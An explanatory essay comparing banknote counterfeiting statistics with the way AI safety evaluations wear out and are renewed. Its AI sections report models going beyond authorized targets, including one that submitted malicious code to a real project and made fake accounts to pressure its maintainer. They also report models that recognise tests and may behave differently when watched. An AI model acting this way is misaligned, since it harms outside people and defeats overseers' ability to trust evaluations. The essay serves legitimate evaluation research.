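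The earlier fall followed a strategy the Bank adopted in 2002. The Bank issued better notes, trained retailers, worked with police and prosecutors, and withdrew old notes faster. Its yearly spending on currency rose from $66 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2006. Because all this happened at once, the national total can't show which part worked, but some of the details can.

The best evidence for the striped notes comes from comparing them with older ones at the same time. Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* estimates that 87 percent of notes in active circulation, leaving out the $5, belonged to the new series by the end of that year. Yet nearly three-quarters of the fakes copied older notes. If the two figures are comparable, an old note was about 20 times as likely to be copied as a new one:

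(0.75 / 0.13) / (0.25 / 0.87) ≈ 20

The true ratio was probably lower, because old notes made up more than 13 percent of circulation earlier in the year. But stricter courts or a fall in cash use would not easily explain even a ratio of ten, since both should affect fakes of old and new notes alike.

Fakes of old notes accounted for more than two-thirds of the total decrease. About 215,000 of the fakes passed in 2006 copied old notes, and only 53,536 fakes of any kind passed in 2010, so fakes of old notes fell by at least 160,000. The new series seems to have worked largely by letting the Bank withdraw notes that were easy to forge.

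The RCMP reported in 2007 that the striped notes had deterred hobbyists, who gave up or kept copying older designs, but that well-financed groups had learned to copy the new notes. In 2008, four years after the striped $100 appeared, more than 63,700 fakes of it entered circulation, mostly in Toronto and Montréal. About 7 or 8 percent of retailers in those cities put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes.

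Arrests had mixed results. Police shut down the Windsor operation in July 2001, but counterfeiting nationwide kept rising for three more years. An investigation in British Columbia in 2003 and 2004 linked more than 115 people to fakes worth about $2.3 million, nearly a fifth of the national total passed and seized in 2004. Many of the suspects then found other suppliers or began printing notes themselves.

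Some later arrests seem to have worked better. The RCMP wrote that counterfeit money "dried up" in Winnipeg after police arrested a ringleader in 2005. Across Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba, the number of fakes passed or seized fell by about half between 2005 and 2006, from 37,317 to 18,829. Nationally, the number passed fell by 29 percent. Because the whole country was using the same new notes, the larger regional fall suggests that local police work helped, though it could also be chance. In June 2006, Toronto police broke up an operation responsible for over $9 million in fakes, more than the face value of all those passed in Canada that year. But the RCMP set up its dedicated counterfeiting teams only in 2006, the year the rate fell below half its peak, so they can't have caused much of the early decline.

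There is less evidence about courts and retailers. The Bank of Canada reported that judges had become less lenient and that shops were checking notes better, but gave no figures for either change. Prosecutors were using its affidavit successfully at sentencing, which makes the claim about judges plausible. How much counterfeiting these changes prevented is unknown.

The RCMP also thought that organized criminals had moved to payment cards. It estimated credit and debit card fraud at almost $400 million a year in 2007, compared with $4 million in fake notes. This explanation fits the timing of the decline in counterfeiting, but not the surge before it. Chant reports that credit card losses were already $142 million in 2001, compared with $6 million from counterfeiting, yet the number of fakes passed more than quadrupled over the next three years.

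The redesign may also have caused the move to cards. The RCMP observed hobbyists switching to card fraud because the new security features discouraged them. If so, better notes reduced counterfeiting but not necessarily crime overall. The RCMP warned that chip cards, which Visa was about to test in Canada, might send criminals back to banknotes. Bank of Canada (2014) shows no such return in the next few years, with 66,687 fakes passed in 2009, but this is a weak test because chip cards spread gradually.

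The evidence suggests that the striped notes and the withdrawal of older ones were the main causes of the fall in counterfeiting from 470 ppm to 35, and that arrests sped it up in some places.

### What polymer added

Spencer explains that the Bank issued polymer notes because the crisis had taught it to replace notes before a problem arose, since confidence is hard to restore. In 2006 it publicly committed to issuing a new series from 2011. Polymer is therefore a cleaner test than the earlier redesigns in one respect, because the Bank did not time it to follow an unusually bad year.

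Canada's counterfeiting rate was about 35 fakes per million notes in 2010 and still 36 in 2014, after every denomination had changed to polymer. The number of fakes then fell by 74 percent in a single year. Coin World, citing the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, credited the drop to polymer.

The RCMP's breakdown complicates that explanation. The number of fake $20s fell from 44,389 in 2014 to 8,707 in 2015, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the total decrease. Over the same period, the number of fakes printed with toner, including seized ones, fell from 32,008 to 3,245. Such a steep drop in one printing method could mean that one or two large operations had closed.

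But counterfeiters rarely copied the polymer notes. Central Banking reported a counterfeiting rate of 0.56 ppm for the polymer series when it made up 75 percent of circulation. If that figure is for 2014, as the polymer share suggests, the paper notes still in use had a rate of about 142 ppm. The large counterfeiting operations may have closed because of arrests or because paper notes were disappearing, but in either case few counterfeiters switched to polymer.

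The low rate after 2015 lasted about a decade. Canadian Coin News' *Bank of Canada eyeing transition to digital currency* gives 11 ppm for 2017, and Blue Line's *Counterfeit currency* gives 7 ppm for 2021. But in 2025 the number of fakes passed rose by 88 percent to 42,204, the most since 2014. Fake $20s more than quadrupled and fake $100s more than doubled. Dividing the 2025 total by the 3 billion genuine notes reported in the Bank of Canada's *Currency* gives about 14 ppm, while scaling up the official rate for 2024 gives 17 ppm. Both estimates are well below the Bank's ceiling of 30 ppm.

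Canada's polymer $20 note was 13 years old in 2025, about the same age as the 1954 series when counterfeiters began to copy it heavily. This may be a coincidence, and the RCMP does not divide its 2025 counterfeiting figures by series.

### More fake dollars, but a lower rate

In the United States, the rate of counterfeiting fell while the amount of counterfeit money grew. Judson used Secret Service records of fakes passed and the Federal Reserve's counts of suspected fakes in the cash it processes.

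| Fiscal year | Fakes passed in the US ($ million) | Suspected fakes per million $100 notes processed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| 2004 | 43.4 | 21.1 |
| 2008 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| 2012 | 80.6 | 12.3 |
| 2016 | 81.6 | 11.4 |
| 2020 | 99.6 | 8.4 |
| 2023 | 102.0 | 7.6 |

The public's losses to counterfeits more than doubled, although inflation accounts for part of the increase. US currency in circulation grew even faster, from about $540 billion in 2001 to $2.3 trillion in 2023, so the value of passed counterfeits fell by about 40 percent relative to currency in circulation. The Federal Reserve's counterfeit rate for $100 notes fell by 82 percent between 2000 and 2023.

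The two measures differ so much partly because different things distort them. If people hoard more genuine notes, the first rate falls even though shoppers are just as likely to receive a fake. Hoarding doesn't affect the Federal Reserve's rate, because hoarded notes don't pass through its machines. But that rate falls if commercial banks get better at removing fakes before they send in their cash. Both errors would exaggerate the improvement, so the true fall may have been smaller than 40 percent.

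Judson converted these flows into a stock of fakes in circulation, and estimated that at most 1 note in 40,000 is fake, and more likely 1 in 80,000. For the upper limit, Judson considered multiplying the Federal Reserve's figures by 30 to include the fakes that reach the Secret Service from elsewhere. That would put fake $100s alone at up to $255 million, which Judson rejected as far too high because fakes caught elsewhere are cruder and don't circulate as long.

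A more realistic ceiling, based on Secret Service records, is $30 million in counterfeit notes circulating at once. The $76 million in fake $100s passed in 2023 would account for about $19 million of that if each note lasted three months, and smaller notes make up the rest.

The US Treasury's 2006 report estimated that 1 in 10,000 notes was counterfeit. The later estimate of 1 in 40,000 is 75 percent lower, a larger fall than either data source supports on its own. Between 2004 and 2023, the Federal Reserve's counterfeit rate for $100s fell by 64 percent, and the value of fakes passed fell by about 38 percent relative to the value of $100s outstanding. Judson acknowledges that part of the lower estimate comes from new evidence that fakes survive only a month or so. That part of the fall does not reflect a change in counterfeiting.

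The timing is some evidence that the 1996 redesign of the $100 reduced counterfeiting. The Federal Reserve found 56.7 suspected fakes per million notes that year and 21.1 in 2004, as new notes replaced old ones. After the 2013 redesign, the rate initially fell much less, from 12.3 in 2012 to 11.4 in 2016. Judson thinks that more secure notes and public education probably explain at least part of the long decline, but that nobody can be certain how much each factor contributed.

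American figures are also evidence against card fraud as a general explanation for falls in counterfeiting. By 2021, card fraud cost about $12 billion a year, more than 100 times as much as counterfeiting, yet the value of fake notes passed had kept rising.

### The euro area and Britain

Changes in euro counterfeiting have not closely matched the timing of redesigns. Police and banks withdrew 860,000 fake euro notes in 2009 and 531,000 in 2012, before the second series came out. The total then rose to a peak of 899,000 in 2015, two years after the first new notes appeared. But the two main targets, the €20 and the €50, were not redesigned until November 2015 and April 2017, and counterfeiting fell over the next few years.

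All the new denominations were in use by 2019, but Mitchell reports in *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse* that the number of fakes rose from 2021 until 2024, when there were 18 per million genuine notes. The ECB counted 20 percent fewer fakes in 2025 and gave a rate of 14 per million, one of the lowest since the euro's launch. No new design appeared in those years, so something else must have caused both the rise and the fall.

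When Britain first issued polymer notes, counterfeiters rarely copied them, but they could still copy paper ones. By 2025 only polymer notes were valid, and the counterfeiting rate was about 41 parts per million, nearly three times the euro area's and well above Canada's. So the material alone doesn't determine how much counterfeiting a country has.

### Fewer fakes or more genuine notes

A counterfeiting rate in parts per million (ppm) can fall because there are fewer fakes or because there are more genuine notes. Canada's recent decline came mostly from fewer fakes. Its rate fell from 36 ppm in 2014 to 9 ppm in 2024, and the Bank of Canada reports that the number of fakes fell by 64 percent. If the number of genuine notes had stayed the same, the rate would have been 13 ppm, so growth in genuine notes accounts for only about 4 ppm of the 27 ppm decline. In the United States, the number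 of fakes passed rose, but the rate fell because genuine currency grew faster.

The growth in the number of notes matters because many of the extra ones may be in safes or drawers. Suppose a country has 1,000 million notes, all in regular use, and 10,000 fakes pass in a year, a rate of 10 ppm. Ten years later it has 2,000 million notes, but people use only 500 million of them for purchases, and 10,000 fakes still pass. The official rate has halved to 5 ppm, even though the number of fakes per million notes in regular use has doubled to 20.

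Duncan Reid, a counterfeit specialist, has argued that the usual measure is flawed for a similar reason. Mitchell's *2025 Summarised* reports that Reid proposes comparing fakes with the notes people use in transactions. Issuers can count notes in circulation much more easily than notes people spend, so a better rate would have to rely on surveys or counts of notes passing through banks.

Counterfeiting can also fall when people use less cash, because counterfeiters need cash sales to pass fakes. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the number of fakes passed in Canada fell by 44 percent, from 33,732 to 18,965. The Bank of Canada had issued no new design since its vertical $10 in 2018, and fake $20s fell by more than fake $10s. The most likely cause is disruption to shopping, but if a redesign had come out in early 2020, it would have looked very successful.

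### Whether rates would have fallen anyway

Issuers often redesign a note when counterfeiting is unusually high, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. If one gang causes a spike, its arrest or retirement will bring the rate down whether or not the issuer changes the note. A simple comparison of the years before and after a redesign would wrongly count that fall as an effect of the new note.

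Staggered issue dates offer a way around the problem. Suppose an issuer redesigns the $20 two years before the $50. During those two years both notes face the same courts, printers and shopping habits, so the effect of the redesign is approximately

change in the $20's rate − change in the $50's rate

This method overstates the benefit of a redesign when counterfeiters switch to another note, as the Canadian experience of the 1970s illustrates. If the counterfeiting rates of the $20 and the $50 both start at 100 ppm, and a new $20 design drives counterfeiters to the $50, the rate for the $20 might fall to 40 ppm while the rate for the $50 rises to 130. The method would then show a reduction of 90 ppm, even though the combined rate, if the two notes are equally common, has fallen only from 100 to 85. Researchers therefore have to look at the combined rate as well as the difference between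 the two notes.

Judson's figures allow a rough version of this comparison for the United States. They give the value of fakes that would be in circulation if the notes the Federal Reserve processes were typical.

| Note | Latest redesign | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | October 2003 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $50 | September 2004 | $300,000 | $1,400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
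| $10 | March 2006 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $5 | March 2008 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 |

If the redesigns had a strong effect, each row should show a fall soon after the redesign, but only the $20 row does. The $10 did not change, the $5 rose, and the $50 rose nearly fivefold before falling back. These are small, rounded amounts for single years, and they would grow with the number of genuine notes even if the rate of counterfeiting stayed the same. They don't prove that the redesigns failed, but they show nothing like Canada's 99 percent fall.

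The most careful published comparison is Mann and Roche's Australian study. It estimates that counterfeiting of the $50 and $100 falls by about 5 percent for each 10-percentage-point rise in the new design's share. If that pattern held until every old note was replaced, counterfeiting of those two denominations would roughly halve. That is a substantial benefit, though much smaller than the falls that Quercioli and Smith recorded.

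Nobody appears to have published a similar study of Canada, although it would be a good candidate. The Bank introduced the striped notes over nearly three years and the polymer notes over about two, releasing different denominations on different dates. According to Moxley and colleagues, it also published quarterly counts by series and denomination. A study could use these to test whether each note's counterfeiting rate fell when its own design changed, and whether counterfeiters moved to denominations not yet redesigned. It would have to account for a few large operations, because one gang in Canada can pass 60,000 fakes, and the effect of a single arrest can be mistaken for that of a new design introduced around the same time.

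## How AI safety evaluations lose value and are renewed

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, or tends to. Like a security feature on a banknote, it can stop working as technology improves, but this sometimes takes only months. Some evaluations measure ability. A tester might give the model problems that the maker of a biological weapon would have to solve, and count the correct answers. Others measure tendency, which matters most when a model works as an agent, running programs and using the internet for hours with little supervision. The tester gives the agent a chance to misbehave and records how often it does.

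### One evaluation in detail

After one of its own tests went wrong, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built an evaluation of how models tend to behave. In July 2026 it had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network. The model went outside the exercise, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations.

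*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common such behavior was. Each exercise named a target the model was allowed to attack and began with a summary of failed attempts on it. Another AI model simulated everything the tested model tried to reach, including the internet. The researchers switched off the developers' filters against hacking for every model. They counted the runs in which the tested model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source program.

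| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
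| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which is often mixed and may not reflect what drove their behavior. They still affect how to interpret the scores. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same tendency might overcome those obstacles, and OpenAI's next two models did attack.

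### Scores that reach the limit

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all get the best possible score. ARC-AGI-3, a capability benchmark rather than a safety test, is the clearest recent example of how fast this can happen. Its simple games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, ARC Prize verified scores of 70.3 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

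On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's setup. A low score can therefore reflect a restrictive setup rather than a lack of ability, and a test of dangerous abilities with similar restrictions could make a model look harmless when it was not.

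Safety tests also reach their limits. By the time of GPT-5.2, OpenAI considered its standard tests for prohibited content "relatively saturated" and had introduced new ones based on difficult conversations with real users.

The meaning of a perfect score depends on what the test measures. On a test of dangerous ability, it shows that the model can do everything the test asks, so the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. On a test of tendency, the best possible score is zero failures, and its value depends on the number of runs. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 percent implies at least 286 runs, because one attack in fewer runs would round to a higher figure. If Opus 5.5 had about 300 runs and never attacked, its true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. A model with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 runs without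 an attack:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

One attack in every hundred opportunities would be alarming in a model that thousands of companies use every day. When a test reaches its limit, evaluators can make the tasks harder or the temptations stronger, or run the test many more times.

### Test material in the training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. This is contamination, and a simple formula shows its effect. Suppose a model has seen a share c of the questions and always gets those right, and that it would answer a share p of unfamiliar questions correctly. Its score is then

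c + (1 − c) × p

A model that can solve 40 percent of unfamiliar questions and has seen 30 percent of the test will score 58 percent. A tester who has a second, secret set of equally hard questions can work backward from the two scores. The public score of 58 percent and the secret score of 40 percent give

c = (0.58 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.30

OpenAI ran into this problem when GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Worried about contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The perfect score on the old test had been impossible to interpret by itself, but the new results showed that recall could not explain all of Astra's advantage.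 The new version will lose value in the same way, because later models can train on text that describes the flaws from the summer of 2026.

Unpublished results are a safer source of questions, but they are scarce. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. If each result counted as one right-or-wrong question, a model with a true success rate of 50 percent would typically score about 11 percentage points above or below that rate by chance.

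On an ability test, contamination makes a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. On a test of how a model tends to behave, contamination can make the model look less dangerous than it is, because published examples may show it which behavior the testers want. Harder questions solve neither problem if they are also in the training data, so the test needs material the model has not seen.

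### Failures that training removes only from the test

Safety tests are meant to help developers fix problems. When a model fails one, the developer will usually try to fix the failure, often by training the model on similar situations. But this training can change how the model behaves in situations like the test while leaving the same tendency intact elsewhere. This can happen even if the model has never seen the test's questions, so a secret set of similar questions would not expose the problem.

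Developers can very quickly fix a failure that an evaluation exposes. SecureBio, an outside organization that tests biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with the separate biological filters turned off, that rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Users were probably never at much risk, since the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. But rerunning the test could show only that OpenAI had fixed the behavior on that test. To learn whether the model would refuse related requests in other forms, SecureBio would need to test it with different ones.

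Two evaluations ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI's exercises also tempt a model to attack something outside its task. Sol attempted to deliver an attack in 7 percent of those runs, and Astra in 32 percent.

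One possible explanation is that OpenAI's training removed the failure only in situations resembling its own test. In September 2026 the company revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how this test related to training and to the incident. It also acknowledged there that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. But the two tests differ in more than their resemblance to the training. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. AISI pointed out that the attacks were still outside Astra's instructions.

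AISI's replay of the original incident is better evidence that good behavior in one form need not carry over to another. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary of previous work that Mythos 5 had been relying on and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four such additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

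Mythos 5 would therefore have done well on a questionnaire about the ethics of this attack. The researchers suggest that its training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details to check this. The remedy is to test the same tendency in an unfamiliar form, preferably one the developer cannot access while training continues.

### Models that recognize the test

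The fourth problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. The model might behave well for that reason and behave differently with real users. Making the questions harder or more secret does not help if their format still reveals that they are part of a test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported the first systematic measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from each category, and asked how likely each transcript was to be a test. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

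Recognition seems to have increased since then. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's investigators looked inside its models for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. They found strong signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

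A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is no more reassuring. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16 percent of samples that it might be in an alignment test, while an earlier GPT-5.5 version did so in 43 percent. Apollo Research, which ran the tests for OpenAI, cautioned that Sol might be less aware or might only be showing its awareness less. Sol also reasoned more often about how it would be graded, and Forkast concluded from this that it had learned to hide its awareness. That conclusion doesn't follow, because OpenAI treats reasoning about grading or oversight as a broad category, separate from the question of whether a model behaves better because it knows it is in an alignment test.

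Researchers can also look for awareness that a model never puts into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity after telling it that it was talking to a real user, and again after mentioning an AI evaluator in the prompt. They then used the difference between the two recordings to sort new prompts into tests and ordinary conversations. This worked better than chance in every model, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

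But at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign that the model recognized a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would show one. So a monitor that reads only what a model writes could miss most cases in which the model recognizes a test. The internal signal may also overestimate recognition, since test questions and users' messages differ in style, and a model can register that difference without connecting it to being tested.

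Some models already suspect they are being tested often enough to stop an assessment. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the Mythos 5 incident because the model suspected a simulation too often for the researchers to trust the results.

Studies disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In another, Hua and colleagues showed that the effect can be large. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it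 behaved in the test as it did with real users. Recognition is less of a worry if testers can show that it has no effect, but they have to show this for each new model. The remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use and to measure how much recognition affects the results.

### Why fewer attacks may not mean a safer model

In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so in 1 percent or fewer. The newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45 percent of the time when asked afterward. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the drop in attempts to better alignment.

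The difficulty is that the attack rate combines two kinds of run. If a model recognizes a share s of the tests, its overall attack rate is

s × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose model A recognizes 95 percent of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 20 percent of the rest. Its attack rate across all tests is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. Model B recognizes no tests and attacks in 1 percent of runs. The evaluation gives them the same score. In real use, if neither suspects a test, A attacks 20 times as often as B.

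Counting attacks only in runs where the model showed no suspicion has at least two weaknesses. The model may have recognized the test without saying so, and these runs may differ from the rest in other ways, for example by offering a weaker temptation. There may also be too few attacks to compare, since at a rate of 0.3 percent, Mythos 5.1 would have attacked about once in 300 runs.

The newer models' greater suspicion that they were being tested may not have caused the drop in attacks. Training that makes a model more careful about its instructions might also make it think harder about its situation, including whether it is in a test. The same training could then have caused both changes, even if the suspicion had no effect on the attacks. When the newer models held back, their written reasoning mainly cited scope or harm, which offers some support for real improvement. But a model trying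 to pass an alignment test would also have a reason to write that.

A model may attack more often if it thinks its targets are simulated, because nobody would get hurt, and less often if it thinks the testers are watching for misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, and the newer Claude models' low rates may understate how often they would.

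AISI nevertheless recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model writes that its environment is simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated. When the researchers later asked various models whether the maintainer was real, all of them sometimes gave invalid reasons for doubting it. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. Every clearly invalid reason favored the conclusion that would have allowed the model to carry on, namely that the maintainer was simulated.

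### Secret prompts and generated scenarios

The most established way to renew a test is to keep part of it secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories such as violent crime and self-harm. Its first full version, released in December 2024, had 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 secret prompts for official grading. Developers can use the practice prompts to improve their systems, but memorizing those prompts doesn't raise a system's official score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the ARC puzzles, with leading scores reported only on the semi-private and private sets.

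Test prompts are hard to keep secret. To test a commercial model, the tester usually has to send the prompts to the developer's servers and rely on the developer not to store them for training. Outsiders also cannot check secret prompts for mistakes. Held-out prompts protect mainly against contamination. If the practice and official prompts have the same style, a developer can train for that style without seeing any official prompts, and the model can learn to recognize it.

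Anthropic has released two open-source tools that generate new scenarios instead. With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to operate, and a third model grades the transcript. AISI used its own version of Petri for the 100 hacking exercises, and an automated process wrote the starting instructions too. Bloom, released in December 2025, starts from a description of a behavior, such as sabotage. It determines what would count as an example, generates scenarios, runs them and scores the results. It can produce different scenarios each time while measuring the same behavior.

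Generated scenarios make memorized answers much less useful. They also make it easy to test a tendency in many forms, which helps if training has corrected only one of them. They do less to keep a model from recognizing a test, because one simulator produces all the scenarios and may leave the same clues in each. GPT-6 Astra's belief that its tool results were fabricated appeared in 89 percent of runs across AISI's diverse exercises, so variety alone had not made them convincing. In January 2026, Anthropic updated Petri to try to make its scenarios more realistic.

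New scenarios also make it harder to compare results over time. If last year's model failed 10 percent of one set and this year's fails 5 percent of another, this year's model may be better or the new set may be easier. AISI avoided this problem by running all eight models on the same exercises. That works as long as the old models are available and somebody pays to run them again.

### How often developers test again

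Developers' safety frameworks specify when a model needs another assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to call for one after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of further improvements. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, instead commits the company to publishing risk reports every three to six months. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties testing mainly to new models and significant changes, without a fixed interval.

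The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter for companies whose models could pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at set points during a model's development and use, which they can define by time, computing power or stage of development. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example if the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

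All these intervals apply to the model, and none sets a date by which a developer must replace a test. A company could repeat the same questions every six months and keep to the schedule. The EU code does require evaluations to be at least state of the art. This puts some pressure on signatories to abandon methods that experts know are outdated, but somebody first has to show that a method no longer works.

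Developers and testers have replaced tests mostly in response to events. OpenAI introduced new content tests when scores on the old ones approached the maximum, rebuilt ExploitBench because of possible contamination, and wrote a new evaluation after the Hugging Face incident. AISI built its 100 exercises after Mythos 5 attacked a real project. ARC Prize is now considering what its next benchmark should measure, and one possibility is whether an AI system can improve itself.

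Outside testers have little time to evaluate a new model. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release and delivered preliminary findings after four days. At that pace, a tester mostly has to use existing evaluations, and a weakness in one of them may be found only after the model is in use.

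## The argument from banknotes to a refresh schedule for AI evaluations

Many central banks start work on a new banknote years before the old one fails, while developers and outside testers have mostly replaced AI evaluations after something went wrong. The contrast suggests that evaluators should also renew their tests on a schedule. Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, so this section reconstructs it, partly from pieces that other people have supplied.

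Others have already compared AI to counterfeiting. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other. One, which they compared to counterfeiters, produced imitation data, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The other, which they compared to the police, tried to tell the imitations from real examples. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, wanted AI systems that pass as human to carry a mark like the EURion constellation. According to *The problem with counterfeit people* (2023), he was borrowing from the "limited but impressive" success against counterfeit money. His proposal is about disclosing AI rather than testing it.

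Others have argued for renewing tests on separate grounds. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) recommends regularly re-evaluating deployed systems on new benchmarks, because old ones grow stale. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose criteria for retiring benchmarks that no longer do their job. Combined with the history of banknotes, these ideas give an argument with five premises:

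1. A fixed detector loses value as whatever it detects adapts.
2. Planned replacement restores that value.
3. Independent layers slow the loss.
4. Checks that outsiders can run add protection.
5. AI evaluations resemble banknotes in the respects that matter.

Therefore, evaluators should renew AI evaluations on a schedule, combine several independent kinds, and let outsiders run some of them.

### Premises 1 and 2: tests wear out and replacements help

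The history of banknotes supports the first premise well. Counterfeiters learned to imitate Canada's color-shifting patch within about a decade, and the makers of the supernote copied the 1996 U.S. $100 bill in about four years. For AI, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

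To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best score and the fifth-best by the uncertainty in that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is

e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is mostly noise and close to 0 when it is clearly real. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the two models score 90 and 88 percent. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as if the test had only 100 questions, the square root of the actual number, so that a few huge benchmarks don't distort the comparison. The uncertainty is then 4.4 percentage points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which they class as high. With all 10,000 questions, the uncertainty would be 0.44 points and the index practically zero.

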